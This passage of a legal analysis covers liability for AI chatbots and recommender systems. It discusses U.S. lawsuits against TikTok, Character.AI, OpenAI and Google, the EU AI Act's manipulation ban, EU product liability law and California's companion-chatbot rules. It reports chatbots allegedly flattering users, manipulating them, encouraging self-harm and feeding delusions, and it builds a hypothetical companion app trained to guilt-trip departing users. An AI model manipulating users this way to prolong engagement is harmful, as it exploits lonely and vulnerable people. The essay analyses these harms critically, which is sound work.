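In August 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, revived part of the lawsuit in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Earlier that summer, the Supreme Court had said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. The Third Circuit reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations are its own expression, they are not information provided by someone else, so Section 230 does not protect them. The court suggested that the answer might have been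 different if the girl had searched for the video. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether TikTok was at fault.

Other appeals courts disagree. The Second Circuit held in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) that recommending posts is part of publishing them, and the Fourth Circuit took a similar view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a suit over a racist mass shooting. Hilbert describes a split among three circuits that the Supreme Court has not yet resolved. The Third Circuit and Goldman both regard recommendations as editorial choices, but Goldman, unlike the court, concludes that Section 230 protects them because the statute covers editing other people's posts.

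*Anderson* makes it harder for a platform to disown its algorithm's recommendations, since the court attributed them to TikTok without asking whether any employee had chosen them. But the ruling may give the company a different defence, because if a recommendation is the company's own expression, it can argue that the First Amendment protects the recommendation.

That defence may be weakest for systems that learn with the least human direction. The *Moody* majority expressly left open the case of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour, without regard to any independent content standards. In *Anderson*, the Third Circuit noted that TikTok's algorithm also took account of facts such as a user's age. A company whose recommender is trained purely on watch time might therefore have a weak claim to be exercising editorial judgement, and stressing how little its staff had to do with the results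 would weaken that claim further.

### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. That October she sued its maker, Character Technologies, in federal court in Florida. She alleged that the company designed the characters to seem human and make children dependent on them, and that it failed to warn parents.

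Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230. In its brief, quoted in George Mason University's slides *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), it compared the case to earlier suits, all dismissed, that had blamed music, films, television and video games for harm. It argued that damages would restrict the public's right to receive protected speech. It also argued that product liability law does not cover a service or intangible ideas, and that Garcia had not identified any legal duty the company had broken.

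In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she was not yet ready to rule that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count.

Hilbert discusses a theory by Austin and Levy that would deny companies a free-speech defence for what their chatbots say. They argue that speech requires "speech certainty", meaning that speakers know what they are saying when they say it. A programmer who writes a fixed message meets that test, but an engineer who trains a language model does not, because she cannot know what it will tell each user. If courts adopted the theory, a company that argued nobody chose the chatbot's words would undermine its own free-speech defence and could still face a product claim. Courts may well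 not adopt it, since listeners have an interest in hearing useful words whoever or whatever produced them.

Lawyers describe Conway's ruling on product status differently. Hilbert says that at least one decision treated an entire chatbot as a product, while Mondaq reports that the question remained open. Conway's order falls between these descriptions, treating Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the failure to check ages, but not where they concerned the ideas or expression within it. That let the claims continue, but judges would find the distinction hard to apply to the companion's pleas, because the words are expression and the reward that made them common is arguably a defect in the app.

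Garcia also sued Google. She alleged that Character Technologies' founders had developed the underlying technology while working there, and that Google later helped their company build the app. Google said that it had no part in designing or managing the app. Conway allowed claims against Google to proceed on the theories that it had supplied a component and substantially participated in integrating it into the product, and that it had knowingly assisted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Under the first theory, an AI firm that merely licensed a sound general-purpose model would be much less likely to be liable than one whose engineers helped a companion-chatbot company tune it.

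Neither theory reached a trial. Khaleej Times' *Google sued after 13-year-old allegedly used AI search to plan suicide, funeral* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several lawsuits brought by teenagers' families. A settlement ends a dispute without a judge or jury deciding who was right. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the disclosure of its training records. Other judges may find Conway's 2025 order persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

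### The suits over ChatGPT

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI's pursuit of engagement had produced a chatbot that would not end dangerous conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The Raines also alleged that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

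In its answer that November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that Adam had told the chatbot about risk factors going back several years, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that if ChatGPT had contributed to his death, it was because Adam had misused it, including in ways OpenAI could not have foreseen. Its terms required minors to have a parent's permission and prohibited users from getting around safeguards.

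The referrals help OpenAI to show that it took some care. But a company that has prepared its chatbot to respond to people in crisis will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a person in crisis using it. The referrals are also compatible with the Raines' theory, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still keep the conversation going. AB 316 still allows defences based on causation and misuse, and OpenAI could raise either without saying that ChatGPT had acted by itself.

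Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that lawyers described eight cases, including Raine's, in a motion to consolidate the suits, and that five of the eight were about deaths, including those of two minors.

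Another complaint, *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in April 2026, relies heavily on what OpenAI's staff allegedly did after a warning. The plaintiff says ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him harass her. According to the excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), OpenAI's automatic safety system deactivated his account in August 2025, but an employee reviewed it and restored access the next day. When she reported him that November, OpenAI allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing. If she proves this, it will matter much less whether anyone could have predicted what GPT-4o would learn, because an employee had looked at the results and let them continue.

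Each plaintiff will still have to prove that ChatGPT caused harm to a particular person. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 630,000 people out of 900 million. Evidence that sycophancy is dangerous in general cannot establish which of these people it harmed.

After a man killed his mother and himself, one estate sued OpenAI in federal court and the other in state court. OpenAI objected to the parallel suits. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that federal judge Richard Seeborg let both continue in April 2026, partly because the cause of the mother's death and the cause of the son's were not necessarily the same question. His ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

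Three suits filed in October 2026, on behalf of Mathias Habib, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, mostly extend the earlier arguments. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that the first alleges a design meant to maximise engagement, while the other two attribute the users' psychosis to months of psychological manipulation.

The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy and died after reducing her medication, sued OpenAI on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT planned the reduction, and they compare this to practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They also point out that OpenAI's Model Spec made protecting copyrighted text a firm rule but gave its guidance on medical advice lower authority. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*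 calls this theory novel. The new part is the use of OpenAI's published ranking of its rules as evidence of a safer design, since the Raines had already made the comparison with copyright. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model it has since withdrawn. It had not yet answered in court.

In November the parents of a thirteen-year-old girl sued Google over conversations about suicide that she had with its AI on her school laptop. Her father intervened before she came to harm. CNA's *Google faces claims student used AI chat on US school laptop* reports that the parents claim Google built its Gemini AI into all its products without warning parents or schools. According to Khaleej Times, the girl's school had blocked the Gemini app, but she could still use the AI features in Google's search engine. The complaint therefore concerns how she got access to the AI as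 well as how it behaved. In the companion case, the company can say that the user chose to install the app. Google said it was reviewing the claims and had worked with medical experts on its safeguards, and it moved the case to federal court.

**Claims by states.** In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on the same day, mainly for claiming that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite its models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement. Florida had brought similar claims in June, and *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Oregon followed in November. A state that proves a company misled parents about safety may not need to establish who chose each of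 the chatbot's replies.

The cases have moved slowly. Early in 2026, a judge granted a request to coordinate twelve California cases and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In August the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). As of December 2026, there seemed to be no reported ruling on whether engagement-driven design had caused any of the deaths, and no reported trial date for the Raines.

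OpenAI is also contesting claims in a Florida federal court over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that a chatbot is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their suits, and on 25 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

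### The argument that nobody chose the behaviour

No American court seems to have accepted or directly rejected the argument that nobody is responsible for what an AI system learned. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt*, though it knew nothing about how the chatbot had been trained. The American rulings depended on the scope of Section 230, the meaning of "speech" and "product", and, in K.G.M.'s case, evidence about design and what the companies knew.

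Hilbert argues that in all these rulings, courts are in effect tracing responsibility through people's choices about a system's objective, data and setting, and about how to respond to harm. He says courts should decide each person's share of responsibility by how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the result was.

This proposal fits the companion case well because it directs attention to the reward for long conversations, but it goes further than what courts have held. The courts in *Anderson* and *Garcia* only allowed claims to continue, and neither said that choosing an objective makes a company responsible for whatever the system learns from it. Hilbert himself accepts that unpredictable results reduce culpability, so a company could still argue that it could not have foreseen this kind of harm.

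Claims about engagement design can also fail for reasons unrelated to learning. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed claims that the design of DraftKings, a gambling service, had addicted its users. According to Mondaq, the judge held that product liability under New York law requires a physical injury. The companion's user, who felt guilty and lost half an hour of sleep, would probably lose in New York even if the company admitted that it had trained the app to plead with her.

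## Laws that do not require intent or fault

To win a negligence case, the companion's user has to prove that a careful company would have foreseen the harm. Lawmakers can spare her that task by banning a practice because of its effects, or by making manufacturers pay for defective products however careful they were, which is called strict liability. The European Union does both. Lawmakers can also prescribe how companies must design a product, as California does for companion chatbots. None of these laws requires proof that anyone meant to manipulate, but questions about what the company knew still come up under all of them.

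### A ban based on effects

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists practices that companies may not engage in at all. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation, has four conditions:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
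3. These have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair the ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, largely reject the reading of "purposefully" that would exempt the companion company because nobody there meant to make users feel guilty. The Commission writes that the ban also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system may learn manipulation from training data that contains many examples of it, or because manipulation can raise the scores that people give the system. The guidelines cite the paper by Carroll and colleagues for the first possibility.

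The Commission reads "purposefully" as still excluding manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the company has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. The guidelines do not define "incidental". A plea that became common because training rewarded it hardly qualifies as incidental. It is less clear whether the term covers pleas that an untuned model occasionally makes because characters in novels do.

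The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, so a court might decide that a technique is purposeful only if a person had the purpose. An authority could then rely on deception instead, which the Commission treats as a separate category and which requires only that the technique has the effect of deceiving someone. The line about sitting in the dark is misleading, but a user who knows she is talking to a program may feel guilty without believing it, in which case the line may not count as deception.

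The third condition is harder for the company to contest, because an effect is enough to meet it. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that pushes some users to exercise without rest or water until one has a heart attack. The ban applies even if the provider did not intend this, provided it failed to take suitable precautions. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, so a guilt trip can still fall under it when the user recognizes the tactic.

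The distortion still has to be substantial, and its size depends on whose behaviour the authority examines. Authorities usually consider the average member of the group that the system affects, but the Commission allows them to consider particular individuals when a system tailors its manipulation. The needy reply that De Freitas and colleagues tested held people for less than half a minute longer than a plain farewell did, which looks minor by the usual standard. If an app pleads only with the few users on whom pleading works, an authority can consider the effect on those users instead.

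**Significant harm.** The ban almost certainly does not cover the half hour of sleep that the companion's user lost. In the Commission's view, short-term and reversible effects may count for less unless they happen often. Authorities should also consider how many people the system affects, how vulnerable they are, and how the harm builds up. The guidelines mention insomnia as a possible result of addictive design. An app that kept thousands of lonely people awake night after night could therefore cause significant harm, even though no single evening would.

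The guidelines give examples of companion apps on both sides of the legal threshold. Their example of psychological harm is an app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. Another app, which uses human-like emotion to keep users engaged, is lawful because it is unlikely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency". A company designing a companion app may not know which description will fit until people have used it for months. This is the best argument that the threshold is too vague for a law with such large fines, although the company can reduce the uncertainty by measuring dependence while people use the app.

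To decide whether harm was reasonably likely, the Commission considers it particularly relevant whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took steps to prevent it. The company need not have intended the manipulation, or even known about it, but can still argue that nobody could have expected serious harm. In practice, the ban is therefore closer to a negligence standard than its wording suggests.

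Children get more protection under Article 5(1)(b), which bans the exploitation of weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority does not have to show that the system impaired an informed decision. One of the Commission's examples is a system that imitates human emotion and manipulates how long children spend with it. Loneliness does not count as a specific social situation, because anyone can experience it, so a lonely adult has to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

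### Who must comply, and who checks

Under the AI Act, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The companion company deploys another firm's model, but under the Act it is the provider of the app it builds on that model. It would be only a deployer if it used someone else's finished chatbot under its own authority. High-risk systems carry extra duties, and Article 25 also makes a deployer responsible as a provider if it puts its name on such a system, substantially modifies it, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

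The Act does not cover research and testing before release, so the company can train and study a manipulative version of its companion without breaching it. This exemption does not extend to trials on real users, so a company that tries out a clingier version on a sample of its customers must comply with Article 5.

The fine for a breach can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the Act caps the fine at the lower of the two, so an AI companion company with a turnover of €10 million would face at most €700,000. The fine goes into public funds. The user may complain to an authority, but to get compensation she needs a separate claim under another law.

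Enforcement has barely begun. IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels* reports that authorities gained the power to enforce the bans on 2 August 2026. Later that month, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which concerned copyright and the safety and security of general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* described incidents at AI labs as the first test of the rules. As of December 2026, no authority seems to have announced a fine for manipulation under Article 5.

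According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and systems built on them by the same company, which would include ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most other systems, so the AI Office may never examine the companion app. Oversight of an app from a small company that licenses its model therefore depends on the staff and priorities of one national regulator.

Krook doubts that the Act will prevent chatbots from manipulating users over long relationships. He accepts that it covers harm that builds up over time, but thinks a chatbot can worsen someone's mental state through months of conversations that each seem insignificant. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider cumulative effects, which partly addresses his concern, but an authority would still need months of private conversations to see the pattern.

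Krook is also sceptical of the Act's transparency rules, because people can become attached to a chatbot that they know is artificial, and there is some evidence that labels increase their trust. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that chatbots in the EU have had to identify themselves as automated since August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches. The companion could comply with that rule and still make its user feel guilty.

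European consumer law may suit her case better. According to the European Commission, the directive on unfair commercial practices does not require significant harm. An authority need only show that a practice was likely to make the average consumer take a commercial decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Commission's separate guidance on the directive counts continuing to use a service as such a decision, so half an hour in a chat could be enough.

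### Strict liability for defective software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets injured people claim compensation without proving carelessness. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether it covered software. Software now counts as a product whether people install it or use it through the cloud, and AI developers such as the companion company count as manufacturers.

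Information is not a product, however, and the company might argue that a sentence in a chat is only information. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The companion's user has a good argument in reply, because her complaint is about a system that repeatedly generates harmful sentences, and the new directive names AI systems as products. No court has yet ruled on that argument under the directive.

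A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) warns that product liability may be hard to apply when a system does harm while working as intended. That would be a serious gap in the companion's case, because its pleas did exactly what its training rewarded. But the directive defines defects by safety, not fitness for use, so a product can be defective even if it performs well on the company's own metric. The company also cannot avoid liability by warning users about every conceivable side effect.

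Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". This comes close to directly rejecting the defence that the system learned the behaviour by itself. A manufacturer is generally not liable for a defect that arose after the product went on sale, but this exemption does not apply if the defect comes from software updates under the manufacturer's control, which include each new round of tuning.

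The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, so a claim by the companion's user would probably fail. She can claim for a medically recognised injury to her psychological health, which the preamble describes as one that affects her general health and could require treatment. Guilt and one night of too little sleep do not qualify, though a diagnosed depression might. Purely financial loss is not covered, so a customer who buys a coat because an AI sales assistant falsely calls it waterproof has no claim under the directive, even if the assistant learned to lie by being trained to make sales.

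A user who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its reward settings, test results and logs. The court can require the company to compile new documents and present them clearly, while protecting trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. A breach of Article 5 might break such a rule, but courts will have to decide whether its ban is a product safety requirement. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the user only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

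These rules reduce the problem of proving causation but do not remove it. Once the user has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such defects, as a burn is typical of an exploding kettle. Depression is harder to attribute because it has many causes, and lonely people are more likely both to become depressed and to use the app. Until there is good research on how companion apps affect their users, the company can plausibly deny that depression is a typical result of manipulative goodbyes.

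### How much of the excuse survives

Under Article 11 of the directive, a manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence resembles the companies' familiar excuse, but the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, and the manufacturer's own ignorance is irrelevant. In a case about the same defence in the 1985 directive, an adviser to the Court of Justice gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a regional journal in Manchuria, which would not have counted as accessible to a European manufacturer. A paper published in English on a public website would plainly count as accessible.

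Relying on this defence is much harder for the company than fighting a negligence case. The company has to prove the defence, whereas in negligence the user has to prove what the company should have foreseen. It also cannot argue that a test would have cost too much, because the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, whatever the expense. The relevant knowledge also keeps advancing while the company controls the product, so a company that is still updating its app in 2028 cannot rely on what researchers did not know in 2026.

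An English case suggests that the defence may offer little protection once a risk is known. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had received blood infected with hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some bags were infected, but no test could then identify which ones. The judge held that a producer who knows of such a risk cannot use the defence merely because it cannot tell which items are affected. If EU courts agree, a company that knows companion apps can learn to plead with users could not use the defence on the grounds that its own app did so too rarely to detect.

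Timing further weakens this defence. According to the European Parliament's summary, the directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. By then the research and incidents that made manipulative goodbyes foreseeable had been public for at least a year. The defence could still help a company when nobody yet understands the danger, such as a slow change in people's relationships after years with an AI companion. The company might have logged every sentence and still have no scientific reason to think the sentences harmful.

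The directive lets governments keep existing rules that exclude the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 directive. Governments can also exclude it for specific types of product if the public interest justifies this.

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing the directive, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. In a country that misses the deadline, a user generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, though judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The 1985 directive still governs products already on sale, but a substantially modified product counts as new. If the companion company retunes its app in 2027 in a way that raises the risk and was not foreseen in its original risk assessment, the new rules will probably apply.

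The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims that do depend on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's proven fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal affects the customer with the leaking coat more than the companion's user. The customer's financial loss falls outside the product directive, so she now depends on national law and consumer rules. The companion app would probably not have counted as high-risk, and its user would normally still have had to prove fault.

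### For and against liability without fault

Custers and colleagues distinguish three grounds for liability: fault, the ability to prevent the harm, and benefit from the activity. Strict liability rests mainly on the ability to prevent harm and partly on benefit. Both grounds apply to the companion company, which can change the reward and earns money when people stay. Custers and colleagues think benefit may become more important as systems grow more autonomous, because their makers may be unable to prevent some of the harm.

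The economist Steven Shavell gave another argument for strict liability in 1980. Negligence law encourages companies to take care, but a careful company pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no reason to do less of a dangerous activity. Suppose the companion company earns $50,000 a year by rewarding long conversations, and the pleas that remain after every reasonable precaution cause $80,000 of harm. Under negligence law, the company makes $50,000 and keeps rewarding long conversations. Under strict liability, it would lose $30,000, so it would stop.

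The same figures can also be used to argue against strict liability. Suppose they describe the whole app, and lonely users value it at $100,000 a year more than they pay. The app then does $70,000 a year more good than harm, but strict liability gives the company a reason to close it. The company could raise its price, but some lonely people could not afford the increase. Strict liability therefore risks removing useful products. That risk is a stronger reason to protect a worthwhile app than to protect a particular reward, such as the length of a conversation, that the company could replace.

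Shavell's argument also assumes that people who are harmed will sue. Few would sue over half an hour of lost sleep, and the directive does not compensate them for it. Strict liability therefore pressures a company to prevent rare, serious injuries but gives it very little reason to prevent small harms to many people.

### California's rules on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. The operator must also maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referrals to crisis services, and from July 2027 the operator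 must report on those referrals to the state each year.

Users whom the operator knows to be minors get further protection. At least every three hours, the chatbot must remind them that it is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Because these duties apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, they depend on its state of mind and give it less reason to find out how old its users are.

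Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an order to stop it and for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. This minimum would help with small harms, because the companion's user would not have to put a price on half an hour of lost sleep. She would still have to show that the violation injured her.

But she has no violation to sue over. She is an adult, she knows the companion is a program, and her conversation had nothing to do with suicide. Even a child who stayed half an hour longer might leave before the next reminder. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more engagement or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. It would also have required independent audits. Legislators removed both requirements before passing the bill. The first was the only duty in the bill that clearly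 covered the companion's pleas.

There were reasons to remove the provision against encouraging engagement. An AI companion that asks how yesterday's job interview went is encouraging engagement, but most users would welcome the question. A company could also have owed $5 million for a single evening if its app made 5,000 manipulative pleas and each counted as a violation. The operator of a harmless companion might have left the market rather than risk a dispute about what "encouraging" means.

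A narrower rule could forbid chatbots from pleading or claiming to suffer after a user says goodbye. Companies would understand it, and regulators could easily test for compliance. But a system still rewarded for long conversations might switch to a tactic the rule did not mention. Legislators could avoid this by regulating the reward, for instance by forbidding companies from using conversation length as a reward when training companion chatbots. Regulators would then need access to training records as well as the app.

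California's legislature also passed a stricter bill for children in 2025. AB 1064 would have banned companion chatbots for minors if they were "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, including encouraging self-harm and putting agreement with the child ahead of accuracy or safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October because he thought it might amount to a complete ban. Read literally, the test comes close to one, since almost any language model can flatter a child once in many thousands of conversations. A limit on how often a chatbot may do so, which the company would have to verify by testing before release, would have been easier to meet and enforce.

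## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users

A rule that makes "the manufacturer" or "the operator" pay does not settle how to divide liability among several parties. In the companion case, the AI firm can truthfully say that it only supplied a general-purpose model, the app company that it never saw how the AI firm trained that model, and both that the user chose to stay. Custers and colleagues warn that when several parties are liable, they may all escape liability by blaming each other.

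### The problem of many hands

The difficulty is older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson pointed out that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible, which he called the problem of many hands. He was dissatisfied with the usual answers of blaming whoever is at the top or everybody collectively, and preferred to ask what each person had caused and whether they had done it willingly.

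Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of "many hands" to software in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) extends it to machine learning. One team defines the task, another picks the data, a third compares trained versions, and a fourth monitors the system after release. Many companies also start from a model that many people at another company built. Its makers designed it for general use, and harm can arise if it doesn't suit the buyer's specific use. The makers may share the blame if they were vague about what the model was suitable for. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless consider tracing such harms a solvable technical problem.

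Aircraft makers have partly solved the problem of dividing responsibility. Custers and colleagues explain that if an engine fails, the airline can claim against the aircraft's manufacturer without finding out who made the faulty part, and the manufacturer can then pursue its supplier. Disputes are harder when the manufacturer alleges misuse and the operator alleges a flaw. The AI companion's pleas could lead to that kind of dispute, because the AI firm's model could already produce them and the app company's tuning made them common.

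### Five layers and three questions

Hilbert proposes to settle such disputes by sorting the human decisions behind an AI system into five layers.

| Layer | What people decide | In the companion case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What training should raise or lower | The app company rewards long conversations |
| 1. Training | Data, design and corrections | The AI firm trains the model, and the app company tunes it on users' chats |
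| 2. Deployment | Audience, instructions and safeguards | The app company offers it to lonely adults without testing goodbyes |
| 3. Use | What to ask of the system | The user says good night |
| 4. Aftercare | Whether to look for harm and correct it | The app company reads its logs, or doesn't |

Hilbert makes investors and the AI developer responsible for the objective, which doesn't fit this case. The AI firm chose an objective for the original model, but the deployer chose the one that made pleas common. Tracing each decision to whoever made it is therefore safer than assigning a whole layer to one type of company. Hilbert's table also assigns aftercare to "end user, consumer, operator", although elsewhere he describes a company's duty to monitor its product. A person under the influence of a manipulative companion is badly placed to monitor it.

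Hilbert asks three questions about the party at each layer. The first, attribution, is whether the conduct was the party's own and what the party intended by it. The second, causation, is whether the party's decision contributed to the harm and whether that kind of harm was foreseeable. The third, apportionment, is the party's share of responsibility, which depends on the first two answers. Hilbert offers no formula for this share and observes that the law has always divided fault by a rule rather than by calculating exact probabilities.

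Hilbert explains degrees of intention with dice. The maker of a die that can land only one way knows what it will show, while the maker of a fair die chooses only the odds. In his example, harm follows whenever a fair die shows the same number five times in a row. He puts the chance at 0.01%, though that is the chance for one chosen number, and the chance for any number is about 0.08%. He suggests that a clear warning might shift responsibility to the person who rolls the die. He compares a language model to a die with astronomically many sides, whose makers are responsible for the odds even though they did not pick the words a user sees.

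Training made the AI companion more likely to say whatever kept people talking. A warning would give users limited protection, because the companion's pleas affect the judgement they need to act on it.

### Intending a method and risking it

Hilbert claims that the chain of human intention behind an AI system never breaks. It may weaken, but a person always chose the objective, even if another AI system does the scoring. He thinks that only a system able to replace all its goals with ones that don't come from any human could break the chain, and that no such system exists.

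The chain of deliberate choices behind an AI system is a good reason to keep looking for the people who made them, but it does not show that any of them did wrong. Every ladder with a hidden crack also results from deliberate choices, even when nobody was careless. Hilbert himself grades culpability from purpose through knowledge and recklessness to negligence, and how much blame anyone deserves depends on those grades rather than on the chain.

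He quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe to connect objectives with results. She thought it nonsense for people to deny intending the means they take to their chosen end. The line comes from an essay on war in which she also defended the distinction between what people intend and what they merely foresee. She was criticising people who choose a method and then deny intending it, whereas the companion company chose only the end, long conversations, and left training to find a method. Until someone at the company knows about the pleas, Anscombe's remark does not show that the company intends them.

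The company is more like a shop owner who pays his staff only commission. If a shop assistant lies to a customer, the owner did not intend the lie, but it is more closely connected to what he wanted than an ordinary side effect, such as the noise of a busy shop, because lying is one way to earn the commission. Until he knows about the lies, he is at most negligent or reckless. If he learns that his best seller lies and keeps the scheme because the lies sell coats, he intends them. If he keeps it for another month only because he needs that long to design a better one, he knows about the lies but does not intend them. Similarly, a company that chooses a training objective risks the methods that training may find, but it intends a method only if it knows about it and wants it to continue.

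Even when responsibility can be traced to a person, there may be nobody who can compensate the victim. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI agent that earns enough to cover its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, Hilbert can trace its objective to the dead owner, but that doesn't help the victim. Leibo and colleagues suggest borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship when its owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize the agent's funds.

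Hilbert is also not a neutral observer. He discloses that he has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, and he thanks a leading plaintiffs' lawyer for inspiring him. His claim that courts are converging on his argument therefore deserves some caution, though his involvement doesn't make the argument wrong.

Porter and colleagues separate questions that Hilbert combines into a single share of responsibility. They would complete the sentence "A is responsible for O" for each party and event, and say which sense of "responsible" they mean. The app company may be morally responsible for the decision to reward length, and the AI firm for failing to mention what it knew. Both are causes of the user's lost sleep, but for Porter and colleagues something either is a cause or isn't, with no degrees. A figure such as 65% is therefore a judgement about fault rather than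 a measure of causal responsibility in their sense.

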